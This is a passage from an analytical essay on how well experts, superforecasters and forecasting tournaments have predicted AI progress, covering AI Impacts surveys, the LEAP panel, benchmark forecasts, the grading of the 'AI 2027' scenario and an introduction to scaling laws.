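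The best measure of how hard a prediction was would be what other people expected at the time. Another reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* proposed asking non-experts which of Kurzweil's new predictions they agreed with, then checking after ten years whether he did better than they did. Someone replied that such data might already exist for the old predictions. He had read *The Age of Spiritual Machines* at school when it came out and noted in the margins whether he agreed with each prediction. He said he would check whether the book was still at home.

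## What surveys of experts show

Surveys are a better record of what people expected than notes in the margins of one book. Researchers have asked AI specialists about human-level AI since 1972, and their answers have been less extreme than the famous quotations.

### Sixty-seven computer scientists in 1972

In the earliest such survey that Muehlhauser could find, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence estimated when computers would reach the intelligence of an adult human. Twenty-seven per cent chose 20 years or less, 32 per cent chose 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent chose more than 50 years.

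I. J. Good had recently guessed 1994 for a machine far beyond any person, and Marvin Minsky had written in 1967 that one generation would be enough. Both were closer to the most optimistic quarter of the respondents than to the middle, which expected human-level AI between 1992 and 2022. The largest group, which expected it to take more than 50 years, was the most accurate, since no such machine existed when the 50 years ended in 2022.

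This survey gives some support to the idea that most early researchers were more sceptical than the ones people quote. But by 1972 Herbert Simon's ten years had passed without a computer chess champion, and the American government had given up on machine translation, so the same people might have answered differently in 1960. The respondents also don't seem to have said how confident they were. Muehlhauser knows of no other survey on the question until 2005.

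### Four surveys by AI Impacts

The longest series of surveys began in 2016. Katja Grace, who found the spreadsheet error in Armstrong and Sotala's study, has led all four rounds for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first round, which invited everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Later rounds asked nearly the same questions, and from 2023 they invited researchers who had published at any of five conferences or in one journal.

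The surveys define "high-level machine intelligence" as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is much harder than matching an average person, because machines must outperform the best workers at every task, including physical ones. Respondents assume that science continues without serious disruption.

Researchers give some respondents three years and ask for a probability for each, and give the others three probabilities and ask for a year for each. They fit a smooth curve to each person's answers and then average the curves. The published date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50 per cent. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement.

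The average can also hide disagreement. Suppose half the respondents are sure the machines will arrive by 2040, and the other half are sure they will not arrive before 2080. The average curve then stays at 50 per cent for forty years, and any year in that period could be given as the 50 per cent date, although no respondent expects the machines to arrive then. Real answers are less extreme but still very spread out. In the 2016 survey, the average curve reached 10 per cent after nine years and 50 per cent after 45.

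| Survey | Answers used | Response rate | 50% date, every task | 50% date, every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | About 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts published the December 2024 round of its survey in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the survey team wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, then removed people it had invited by mistake. The expected wait for high-level machine intelligence had fallen from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in this round. The answers were more than a year and a half old when they were published, so they do not show what researchers think in 2026.

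### Why the date moved

Between 2016 and 2022, the date by which experts expected AI to be able to do every task moved only two years earlier, although OpenAI released GPT-3 in that time. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, it moved 12 years earlier. (The usual figure, which Sarma and colleagues also give, is 13 years, but that implies a 2022 date of 2060 rather than the 2059 AI Impacts first published.) The date for every occupation moved 48 years earlier between the same two surveys.

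AI Impacts calls the interval between the two surveys "an eventful fourteen months". ChatGPT and the more capable GPT-4 both came out during it. The questions were worded almost the same way in both surveys, so wording cannot explain much of the shift. The wider range of conferences might explain some of it. But the December 2024 survey drew on the same six sources as the one before, and the predicted date still moved five years closer.

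AI Impacts takes a new sample each time, so its surveys cannot show whether individuals changed their minds. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). These respondents' combined forecast had moved from 2062 to 2076, but there were too few of them for the change to be statistically significant. A new sample in the same study gave answers similar to those of 2016.

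The shift most likely happened because researchers saw what ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do. If so, most of them revised their dates only after a product came out, even though GPT-3 had been available for two years and a few people, such as Sam Bowman, had already seen what it implied. The four surveys of thousands of specialists would then have recorded the surprise more than they helped anyone avoid it.

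### Tasks and occupations

The last column of the table is hard to reconcile with the one before it. "Full automation of labor" means that people could build machines to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) describes the two questions as logically equivalent. Yet the dates have always been at least 56 years apart, and in 2022 the gap was more than a century.

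AI Impacts randomly assigns the two questions to different people, so each respondent may have been consistent. Random assignment also makes it very unlikely that one group was more optimistic than the other. Either the wording or the preceding questions must have changed the answers.

Respondents asked about "all occupations" predicted later dates than those asked about "every task". Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation requires machines to be in use in the economy as well as capable of the work. The definition requires only that people could build such machines, but respondents may still have considered unions, laws and nervous customers. Another possible reason is that the occupations group first considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and named one that they expected to be among the last to be automated. They may then have based their answer on that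 job, while the tasks group may have had no such difficult example in mind. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, found the gap surprising, and Portfolio reports that the researchers still consider its cause unclear.

Most news reports give only the earlier date. *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022) acknowledges that leaving out the occupations question biases the headline figure. Quoting 2098 as the field's expectation would be about as justified as quoting 2042. Sarma and colleagues estimate that even when the definition stays the same, different ways of asking about it can shift the date by 10 to 15 years.

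### Milestones that have come due

In 2016 respondents also gave dates for 32 narrower tasks. Some of these forecasts can now be compared with events:

| Task | Median forecast in 2016 | Reached | Grounds for dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | 2019 | The program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker but never entered the tournament |
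| Beat the best players of the video game *StarCraft II*, using a video of the screen | 2022 | Arguably 2019 | DeepMind's AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of players, but it received data from the game instead of watching the screen |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant | 2022 | Not yet | Some robots can fold clothes, but slowly |
| Translate as well as a bilingual amateur | 2024 | About 2023 | The answer depends on the languages and the kind of text |
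| Write a high-school history essay that would earn a high mark | 2026 | 2022–2023 | The essay also had to get past plagiarism detectors |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2049 | Not yet | A famous name on the cover could sell a mediocre book |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates | 2050 | 2025 | The Chinese company DeepSeek tested its model on the previous year's problems, whose solutions were public |

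The forecasts for games and writing were good, though mostly a little too late. The 2016 respondents did much worse at predicting the order in which machines would reach the goals. They expected a robot that folds laundry about 28 years before a program that could match the best young mathematicians, but the program came first. People outside the field would probably have made the same mistake.

These seven tasks are a small selection, and a different selection could make the researchers look better or worse. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues reported that respondents expected machines to reach 20 of the 32 milestones within ten years. That decade has now ended, but anyone counting the successes must first decide whether cases like *StarCraft* qualify.

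The 2023 survey has the same problem. Its respondents gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI could set up a payment website from scratch, download and adapt a language model without help, and create a song indistinguishable from a new one by a popular musician. Six months before they answered, "Heart on My Sleeve", an imitation of the singers Drake and The Weeknd, became a hit online. Its anonymous creator said he had written the song himself and used AI for the voices. Whether AI had reached the goal before the survey began or had barely started on it depends on how strictly the goal is judged.

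### A panel that answers repeatedly

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in the summer of 2025. Every month it surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. It also surveys members of the public for comparison. Some questions are about benchmark scores a few months ahead, so the forecasts can soon be checked, and others are about developments decades away.

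The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can see who has changed their mind. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares how 264 experts and superforecasters rated, on a ten-point scale, how important AI would be by 2040 in the first and eighth waves of the survey. Over the nine months of rapid progress between those waves, the experts' average rose by only 0.20 points and the superforecasters' by 0.39. About three-quarters of the participants stayed within a point of their earlier answer.

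The eighth wave, in April and May 2026, also covered artificial general intelligence (AGI). Here AGI means a system on sale to customers that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks. It must cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour. Panelists estimated the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, if it did.

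The median expert gave an 80 per cent probability and the year 2050, with a quarter of the chance before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, with a median year of 2047.

The date of 2050 therefore does not account for the 20 per cent chance that the panel will not agree before 2100. Multiplying the medians gives a rough overall probability of 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065, so the probability passes 50 per cent between those years. A footnote in the institute's summary describes a different test, in which the system must beat "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This is a harder standard than the 90th percentile, and it is unclear how much the difference influenced the answers.

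LEAP also corrected how it reported a question from its first wave. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, and predicted what share of the panel would eventually say each one best matched reality. On average, they predicted that 23 per cent would choose rapid progress, but the institute had announced this as a 23 per cent chance that rapid progress would happen.

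A reader objected in November 2025 that a share of votes is not a probability. Someone who predicts that a candidate will win 55 per cent of the vote may be nearly certain that the candidate will win the election. Similarly, a panelist who expected 30 per cent of the panel to choose slow progress would answer "30" whether 51 or 99 per cent sure of that figure. The institute rewrote its report to say that the average expert expected 23 per cent of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

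The same reader thought the slow scenario was far too ambitious to be the bottom of the scale. In it, household robots made coffee and loaded dishwashers, and AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" also covered anything slower, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. That answers part of the objection, but it also means panelists reading the same text disagreed about the present as well as the future.

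### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can register a forecast and update it at any time. According to Sarma and colleagues, its forecasts for the arrival of both "weak" and "strong" forms of AGI had moved from about 50 years away to about five by 2025.

These dates also depend on the exact conditions for AGI. For weak AGI, a single system must pass an old form of the Turing test, do well on certain language puzzles and on the mathematics part of an American university entrance exam, and learn to explore every room in a 1984 video game, *Montezuma's Revenge*. Strong AGI also requires a robot that can assemble a model car. Companies have little to gain from putting one system through all the tests for weak AGI, and the Loebner Prize, the contest that supplied the Turing test, has ended. Machines could therefore be able to meet the conditions well before anyone demonstrates it.

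### Who answers

Ninety per cent of the people AI Impacts wrote to in December 2024 did not reply. If their views differ from those of the people who did, the published dates do not represent the field. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) had the same concern about the previous round and suspected that researchers who saw no danger in AI had ignored the invitation.

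Grace replies to such doubts in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and about 95 per cent of those who answered any question in 2023 finished the survey, so few can have quit in annoyance. Respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of superhuman machines gave the same median chance of human extinction or a similar disaster, 5 per cent, as the whole group. Grace is defending her own survey, but this is good evidence that worried people did not produce that figure.

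The survey is weaker evidence about when high-level machine intelligence will arrive. The clearest sign of bias is that people who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to reply, and those who did reply expected it sooner. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less. If these researchers share the views of their leaders, some of whom expect AGI within one to four years, their absence also makes the published date later than the field as a whole expects.

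Survey results can depend more on whom the surveyors ask than on who replies. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting of leaders in AI safety gave a median date of 2033 for a 50 per cent chance of AGI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an October 2026 survey of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews, in which 22 per cent said that AGI already existed and another 44 per cent expected it within five years. Cybernews counted as AGI any system that matched a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual work, so its results do not contradict the later dates from AI Impacts and LEAP.

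Even a perfect sample of researchers would know little about when a machine will do something no machine has done. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes roughly half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts to disagreement among the experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. Grace sees little reason to think the AI Impacts forecasts are highly reliable. She collects them partly because people used to claim that nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction. A survey can settle that question because it is about what researchers believe.

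## Forecasts of AI progress whose outcomes are known

Most dates researchers have given in surveys are still in the future. Since 2021, though, several groups have asked forecasters about AI results only months or a few years away, and enough deadlines have passed to compare the forecasts with what happened.

### How a tournament works

In a forecasting tournament, the organisers write questions that each have a deadline and a rule for settling the answer. Participants give probabilities, and the organisers score them after the deadline. The usual measure is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gave an event a 70 per cent chance scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50 per cent to everything scores 0.25.

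Because the difference is squared, forecasters can expect the best score when they state the probability they actually believe. A forecaster who believes there is a 70 per cent chance and says so can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. Claiming to be certain would give a perfect 0 seven times in ten and the worst possible score of 1 the other three, for an average of 0.30.

When forecasting a quantity such as a test score, participants assign probabilities to many possible values. They are well calibrated if about nine in ten results fall inside the ranges they gave a 90 per cent chance.

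Superforecasters are people who consistently forecast well. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) puts them at about 1.5 per cent of a group who had volunteered out of interest in the subject. It also points out that tournament questions are much more clearly defined than real-life questions. It is easier for organisers to ask what score a program will get on a test than whether a machine will understand what it reads.

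### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, paid for forecasts of the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by the end of June in each year from 2022 to 2025. The forecasters made their predictions on Hypermind, a website that pays people for accuracy. One benchmark, MATH, consists of problems from mathematics competitions, and another, MMLU, of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to professional level. The third tested whether programs could recognise actions in videos, and the fourth whether they could recognise pictures subtly altered to fool them.

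| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90 per cent ranges. The forecasters had expected MATH scores to reach 52 per cent in 2025, so progress was about three years ahead of their forecast. Steinhardt had found even that forecast surprisingly bold.

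Nearly all of the error in the MATH forecast came from one model, Google's Minerva, which raised the best score from about 7 per cent to 50 per cent. Google released the result on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. If the question had closed a day earlier, the forecast would have been too high.

The forecasters may not have tried very hard, since the prize money for each benchmark averaged about $80 a person over four years. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to a team with a good record, and that team had estimated only about a one-in-four chance that MATH scores would pass 50 per cent by 2026.

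After the first year, Steinhardt published his own forecasts. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that by June 2023 the best scores were 69.6 per cent on MATH and 86.4 per cent on MMLU. These results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts, so neither was far from the middle of his range. The crowd on Metaculus did slightly better, and the Hypermind forecasters did worst. In the summer of 2022, Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU was 72.5 per cent, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining two published methods would already give 74.2 per cent.

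He had also published his reasoning, so he could check whether he had been right for the right reasons. He had listed several ways MATH scores might rise and could easily imagine a gain of 14 points; the actual gain was about 18. Most of the improvements on his list happened, but he had forgotten that developers usually also train larger models on more data. He considers his reasoning good but incomplete, and warns that two forecasts are a very small sample.

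The contest is not enough to support Sarma and colleagues' claim that machine-learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, because Steinhardt judged the researchers differently each year. In the first year he relied on what they said in hallway conversations, and in the second on written forecasts with a small reward for accuracy. He suspects that writing the forecasts down made people take more care, and that the experts who bother to register a forecast know more than those who don't.

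### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The written forecasts came from a much larger exercise that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, with 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that it lasted four months and had four stages, with rewards both for accuracy and for arguments that made other people more accurate. Participants first forecast alone. They then debated in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, before the organisers merged the groups and had them debate again. They typically spent dozens of hours on the exercise, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), so lack of effort is a poor explanation for their mistakes.

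By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. Four of these were about AI test results, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened. (QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension on long passages.)

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' probability ÷ superforecasters' |
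|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Neither group expected any of these results, though at least one participant had written that Steinhardt's first results were "a warning to not underestimate future progress".

The superforecasters' first-stage forecasts for MATH were even lower. They gave a 5 per cent chance of a score above 55 per cent in 2024, although Minerva had nearly reached that score before most of them answered. Steinhardt thinks they had missed Minerva's result, perhaps because they ran short of time, while some of the AI experts had seen it.

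### How much one medal proves

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In July 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of its six problems, enough for a gold medal. Experts had given this an 8.6 per cent chance and superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Their Brier scores, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible, were 0.84 and 0.95.

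The experts had given the medal a probability of 8.6 per cent, about 3.7 times the superforecasters' 2.3 per cent. After the medal, someone who had thought the two groups equally likely to be right about AI should therefore favour the experts by 3.7 to 1, a probability of about 79 per cent.

The same ratio can be calculated for each of the other three results, but multiplying all four would be valid only if the results were independent, and they weren't. Their product, about 65 to 1, would otherwise be nearly conclusive. Most of the results came about because language models improved faster than people expected. A superforecaster who had known in 2022 that MATH scores would rise sharply would have raised the other three probabilities too.

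In the extreme case, either all four results happen or none do, so they count as one piece of evidence, worth between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. The true figure must lie between that and 65 to 1, but nobody can say exactly where, because the organisers collected a probability for each result and not for the combination.

The next large batch of questions comes due in 2030. One asked how likely the philosopher Nick Bostrom was to affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts said 9 per cent and the superforecasters 1 per cent. If he does, the outcome will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91. A forecaster who gives low probabilities to dramatic events can therefore look accurate for years without having shown much skill.

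### Losing to a ruler

Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored about as well as a participant at the 3rd percentile.

Individual participants did not beat two simple rules that need no knowledge of the subject. One predicts that nothing will change, and the other assumes that the latest trend will continue at the same rate. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules predict both well. AI benchmark scores change quickly, so this result is not a reason to expect AI progress to stop.

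This result has a precedent in political forecasting. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) cited a long-running study in which political experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation. The paper still gave a fairly hopeful view of AI forecasting, partly because computer hardware and several other technologies had progressed so regularly, and partly because averaging many forecasts usually improves them.

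In the tournament, taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, which made the group slightly more accurate than the no-change rule but not more accurate than trend extrapolation. The median helps because individual errors partly cancel out, but it can't remove an error that most people share, and nearly everyone had underestimated AI.

On green technology, both groups made the opposite mistake and expected too much progress. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. The experts predicted more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less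 accurate on climate. The two fields had different experts, but the AI experts may have done better mainly because specialists tend to be optimistic about their own subject, and the more optimistic forecasts about AI happened to be closer.

The institute had also hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge whose long-range views to trust. It found almost no correlation between how well people did on the 38 questions and how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100.

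### Forecasts for 2025

By the end of 2024 many forecasters had been through several surprises, and some had learned from them. A website called AI Digest collected forecasts for 2025 from 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals who expected very capable machines soon. Half of them thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

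| Question | When forecasting began | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple office tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
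| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right, and the one for SWE-bench Verified was too high. The FrontierMath forecast looks less impressive given when it was made. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24 per cent on that benchmark. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that this score already exceeded the median end-of-2025 forecast from people who answered before the announcement. Those who answered afterwards gave much higher figures.

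Some forecasts missed for reasons that had little to do with AI's abilities. On Cybench, several respondents expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, faulty test problems may have held scores down. Epoch AI doubted this because it thought only 5 to 10 per cent of the problems had errors. But in February 2026 OpenAI reported an audit that found faulty tests in at least 82 of the 500 problems.

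The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. Part of the survey's starting figure was months out of date, and the real rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 did no better overall than those who expected them later.

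### Forecasts for 2026

Forecasts from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, show that people still underestimate AI progress on some benchmarks. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent on one set of problems soon after the survey closed.

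The set had only 15 problems, as a reader of the institute's post pointed out, so four years of expected progress in a few weeks amounted to only a few more correct answers. The forecast of 14 per cent meant about two correct answers, and GPT-5.2 got five. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 was therefore clearly better than any one of them, but only two problems ahead of the four combined.

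In April and May 2026 the panel forecast METR's time horizon for the end of the year. This is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. The median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos, as the Forecasting Research Institute notes. The question will not be settled until the end of December, but progress would have to almost stop for the experts' median to be right.

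Forecasters who know about this pattern can still fall into it. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the 2020 report on biological anchors and came third among AI Digest's 421 forecasters, published predictions in January 2026 for the year ahead. She writes in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that by early March her forecast for METR's 50 per cent time horizon already looked clearly too conservative.

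### "AI 2027" and other forecasts that ran early

Some people have overestimated AI progress. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation, published "AI 2027", a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become far cleverer than people during 2027. Eli Lifland, a co-author, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its dates were close to the lead author's median estimate when the writers began work. The writers wanted the scenario to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, knowing that each added detail made it less likely to come true.

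Early in 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the predictions for 2025 in its scenario *AI 2027*. For each measurable prediction, it compared the actual pace of progress with the scenario's. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the overall pace, averaged across categories, at about 65 per cent of the scenario's. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75 per cent, but nearly half of them were about computing power, and the group did not want that category to dominate.

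The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted. Its annual revenue rate was about $20 billion at the end of the year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. One of the scenario's authors later wrote in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts that revenue had since moved further ahead of the forecast.

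"Uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up AI research, was the furthest behind. A METR trial published after the scenario found that experienced programmers took longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. The authors therefore lowered their estimate of the starting level of uplift, and their new estimate for the end of 2025 is about the same as their old one for the start. In a comment, the AI Futures Project says that this corrects the baseline and does not mean uplift stood still.

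The grade for the forecast of time horizons depends on which graph the grader uses. Progress was at 66 per cent of the pace on the graph first published, which a strict grader would use because it is the one readers saw. That graph contained an error, and progress was at 104 per cent of the pace that the forecasters' model should have shown.

The authors graded their own forecasts, and some of their successes were easy. For example, they admit that their description of how companies train models was already true when they published it. But few forecasters publish so many checkable numbers, and these authors reported a score worse than they had hoped for. At 65 per cent of the pace they forecast, the events they had set in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or about a year later once they allow for slower growth in computing power and staff. They moved their own dates later during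 2025, then slightly earlier in the update that the AI Futures Project published in August 2026.

Other forecasts for 2025 did worse. Elon Musk said that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human" that year, a statement that *2025 in AI predictions* marks as mostly false. It also records a forecast that gave a 60 per cent chance of an OpenAI model solving a Millennium Prize problem, but none did in 2025. These problems are a few famous mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar reward.

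*Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI. The essays sketched AI revenue reaching an annual rate of about $100 billion. Using figures from spring 2026, the scorecard judged that revenue was well behind that forecast. That verdict may not last, since Reuters reported in August that Anthropic's annual revenue rate alone had passed $65 billion.

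### Too soon, then too late

Forecasters in the 1950s and 1960s mostly expected advances decades too early, while those in 2021 and 2022 expected test results years too late. One reason is that the two groups lacked different information. Herbert Simon had a few working programs and a distant goal, but he did not know how many inventions he still needed. His estimates left out the obstacles he was unaware of, so his dates were too early. By 2021 developers had a method that kept improving as they made networks larger and trained them on more text. How fast it would improve remained uncertain, and after so many disappointments a low guess seemed prudent.

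A small error in a yearly rate can spoil such a forecast. A retrospective on Cotra's 2020 model, quoted by a reader under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that she was close on spending and the price of computing, but had assumed that better methods would make training only 30 per cent more efficient each year. The retrospective puts the true figure at 200 per cent, though estimates of this rate vary widely. Over five years, 30 per cent a year compounds to a gain of less than 4 times, and 200 per cent to a gain of 243 times. She had based her figure mainly on a study of an easy task, for which researchers had already found most of the improvements.

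The limits of the scoring scale explain part of the pattern. When the best score on a test is 7 per cent, later scores can't fall far below any sensible forecast, but they can exceed one by 80 points. Near the top of the scale, the large errors are overestimates, as they were for SWE-bench Verified. Tournament organisers also like new benchmarks on which programs still do badly, so many of their questions are about tests with low starting scores.

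Forecasters' apparent record also depends on which subjects they were asked about. Companies have a strong incentive to train their systems for published tests, which is especially feasible when a computer can check the answers. Developers of laundry-folding robots have no such test to train for, and these robots are already years behind the date that researchers gave in 2016. If forecasting tournaments had included as many questions about housework as about mathematics, recent forecasters might be seen as too optimistic.

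### Test scores and what people wanted from them

Even when a forecast of a benchmark score is accurate, people can disagree about what the score means. In August 2023 a paper reported 84.3 per cent on MATH from a version of GPT-4 that could write and run its own programs. Readers of Steinhardt's post disagreed about whether this should count. One objected that the human contestants had no calculators and that a short program can solve many of the problems by trying every possible answer. Another replied that it made no sense to forbid a machine a tool it would have in practice. Both arguments are reasonable, and the answer depends on whether one wants to know how well the machine reasons or what it can get done.

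The same difficulty is greater with research. Epoch AI observes that RE-Bench problems are neat and self-contained, with quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many jobs at once. A program can therefore beat human experts on the benchmark, as one did in 2025, without being able to replace a researcher. Similarly, the tools that slowed experienced programmers down in the METR trial were doing well on coding benchmarks at the time. But the trial covered one group of people working on software they knew well. In a later survey of Anthropic's own technical staff, the median estimate was that AI doubled their coding speed, though people are not very good at judging how much AI speeds them up.

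By the end of 2025, customers were paying the three companies at almost twice the rate that a group of unusually enthusiastic forecasters had predicted. Most of those customers presumably did not care about benchmarks, so the revenue is evidence against the view that AI improves on tests as fast as enthusiasts expect but becomes useful as slowly as sceptics expect. Revenue is an imperfect measure of usefulness too, because people also pay for things they are only trying out.

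Forecasters could ask directly about the achievements they care about, but it is harder to judge whether those have happened. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer, after AI systems had proved dozens of obscure theorems, she decided that the prediction had clearly failed, but when she came to score it, she found the result more ambiguous.

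## Whether new abilities can be predicted from measurements

Forecasters who misjudged benchmark scores after 2021 had only published results to work from. Developers can also train a series of small models, measure each one, and extrapolate the trend to a larger model they have not built yet. This works very well for a language model's average error in predicting the next token, but users do not care about that quantity.

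### Scaling laws

That quantity is the loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts the next piece of text. If the model gave a probability of p to the piece that came next, its loss on that piece is −ln p. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one tenth gives 2.30, and certainty gives 0. Researchers average the loss over a large body of text that the model did not see in training.

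Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured the loss of transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion connection strengths, or parameters. When training text was plentiful, the loss L depended on the number of parameters N in a simple way:

L(N) = (N₀ / N)^0.076

Here N₀ is a constant. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, whatever the model's initial size. Kaplan and his colleagues found similar laws for the amount of training text and compute, and some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The exponent for compute was 0.050, so halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute. Improvement at that rate is expensive, but a company could estimate the loss a model would reach before paying to train it.

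Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind and split the loss into three parts:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

D is the number of pieces of text in training. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can be sure what comes after "my favourite colour is". The term with N is the penalty for the network's limited size, and the term with D is the penalty for the limited amount of training text.

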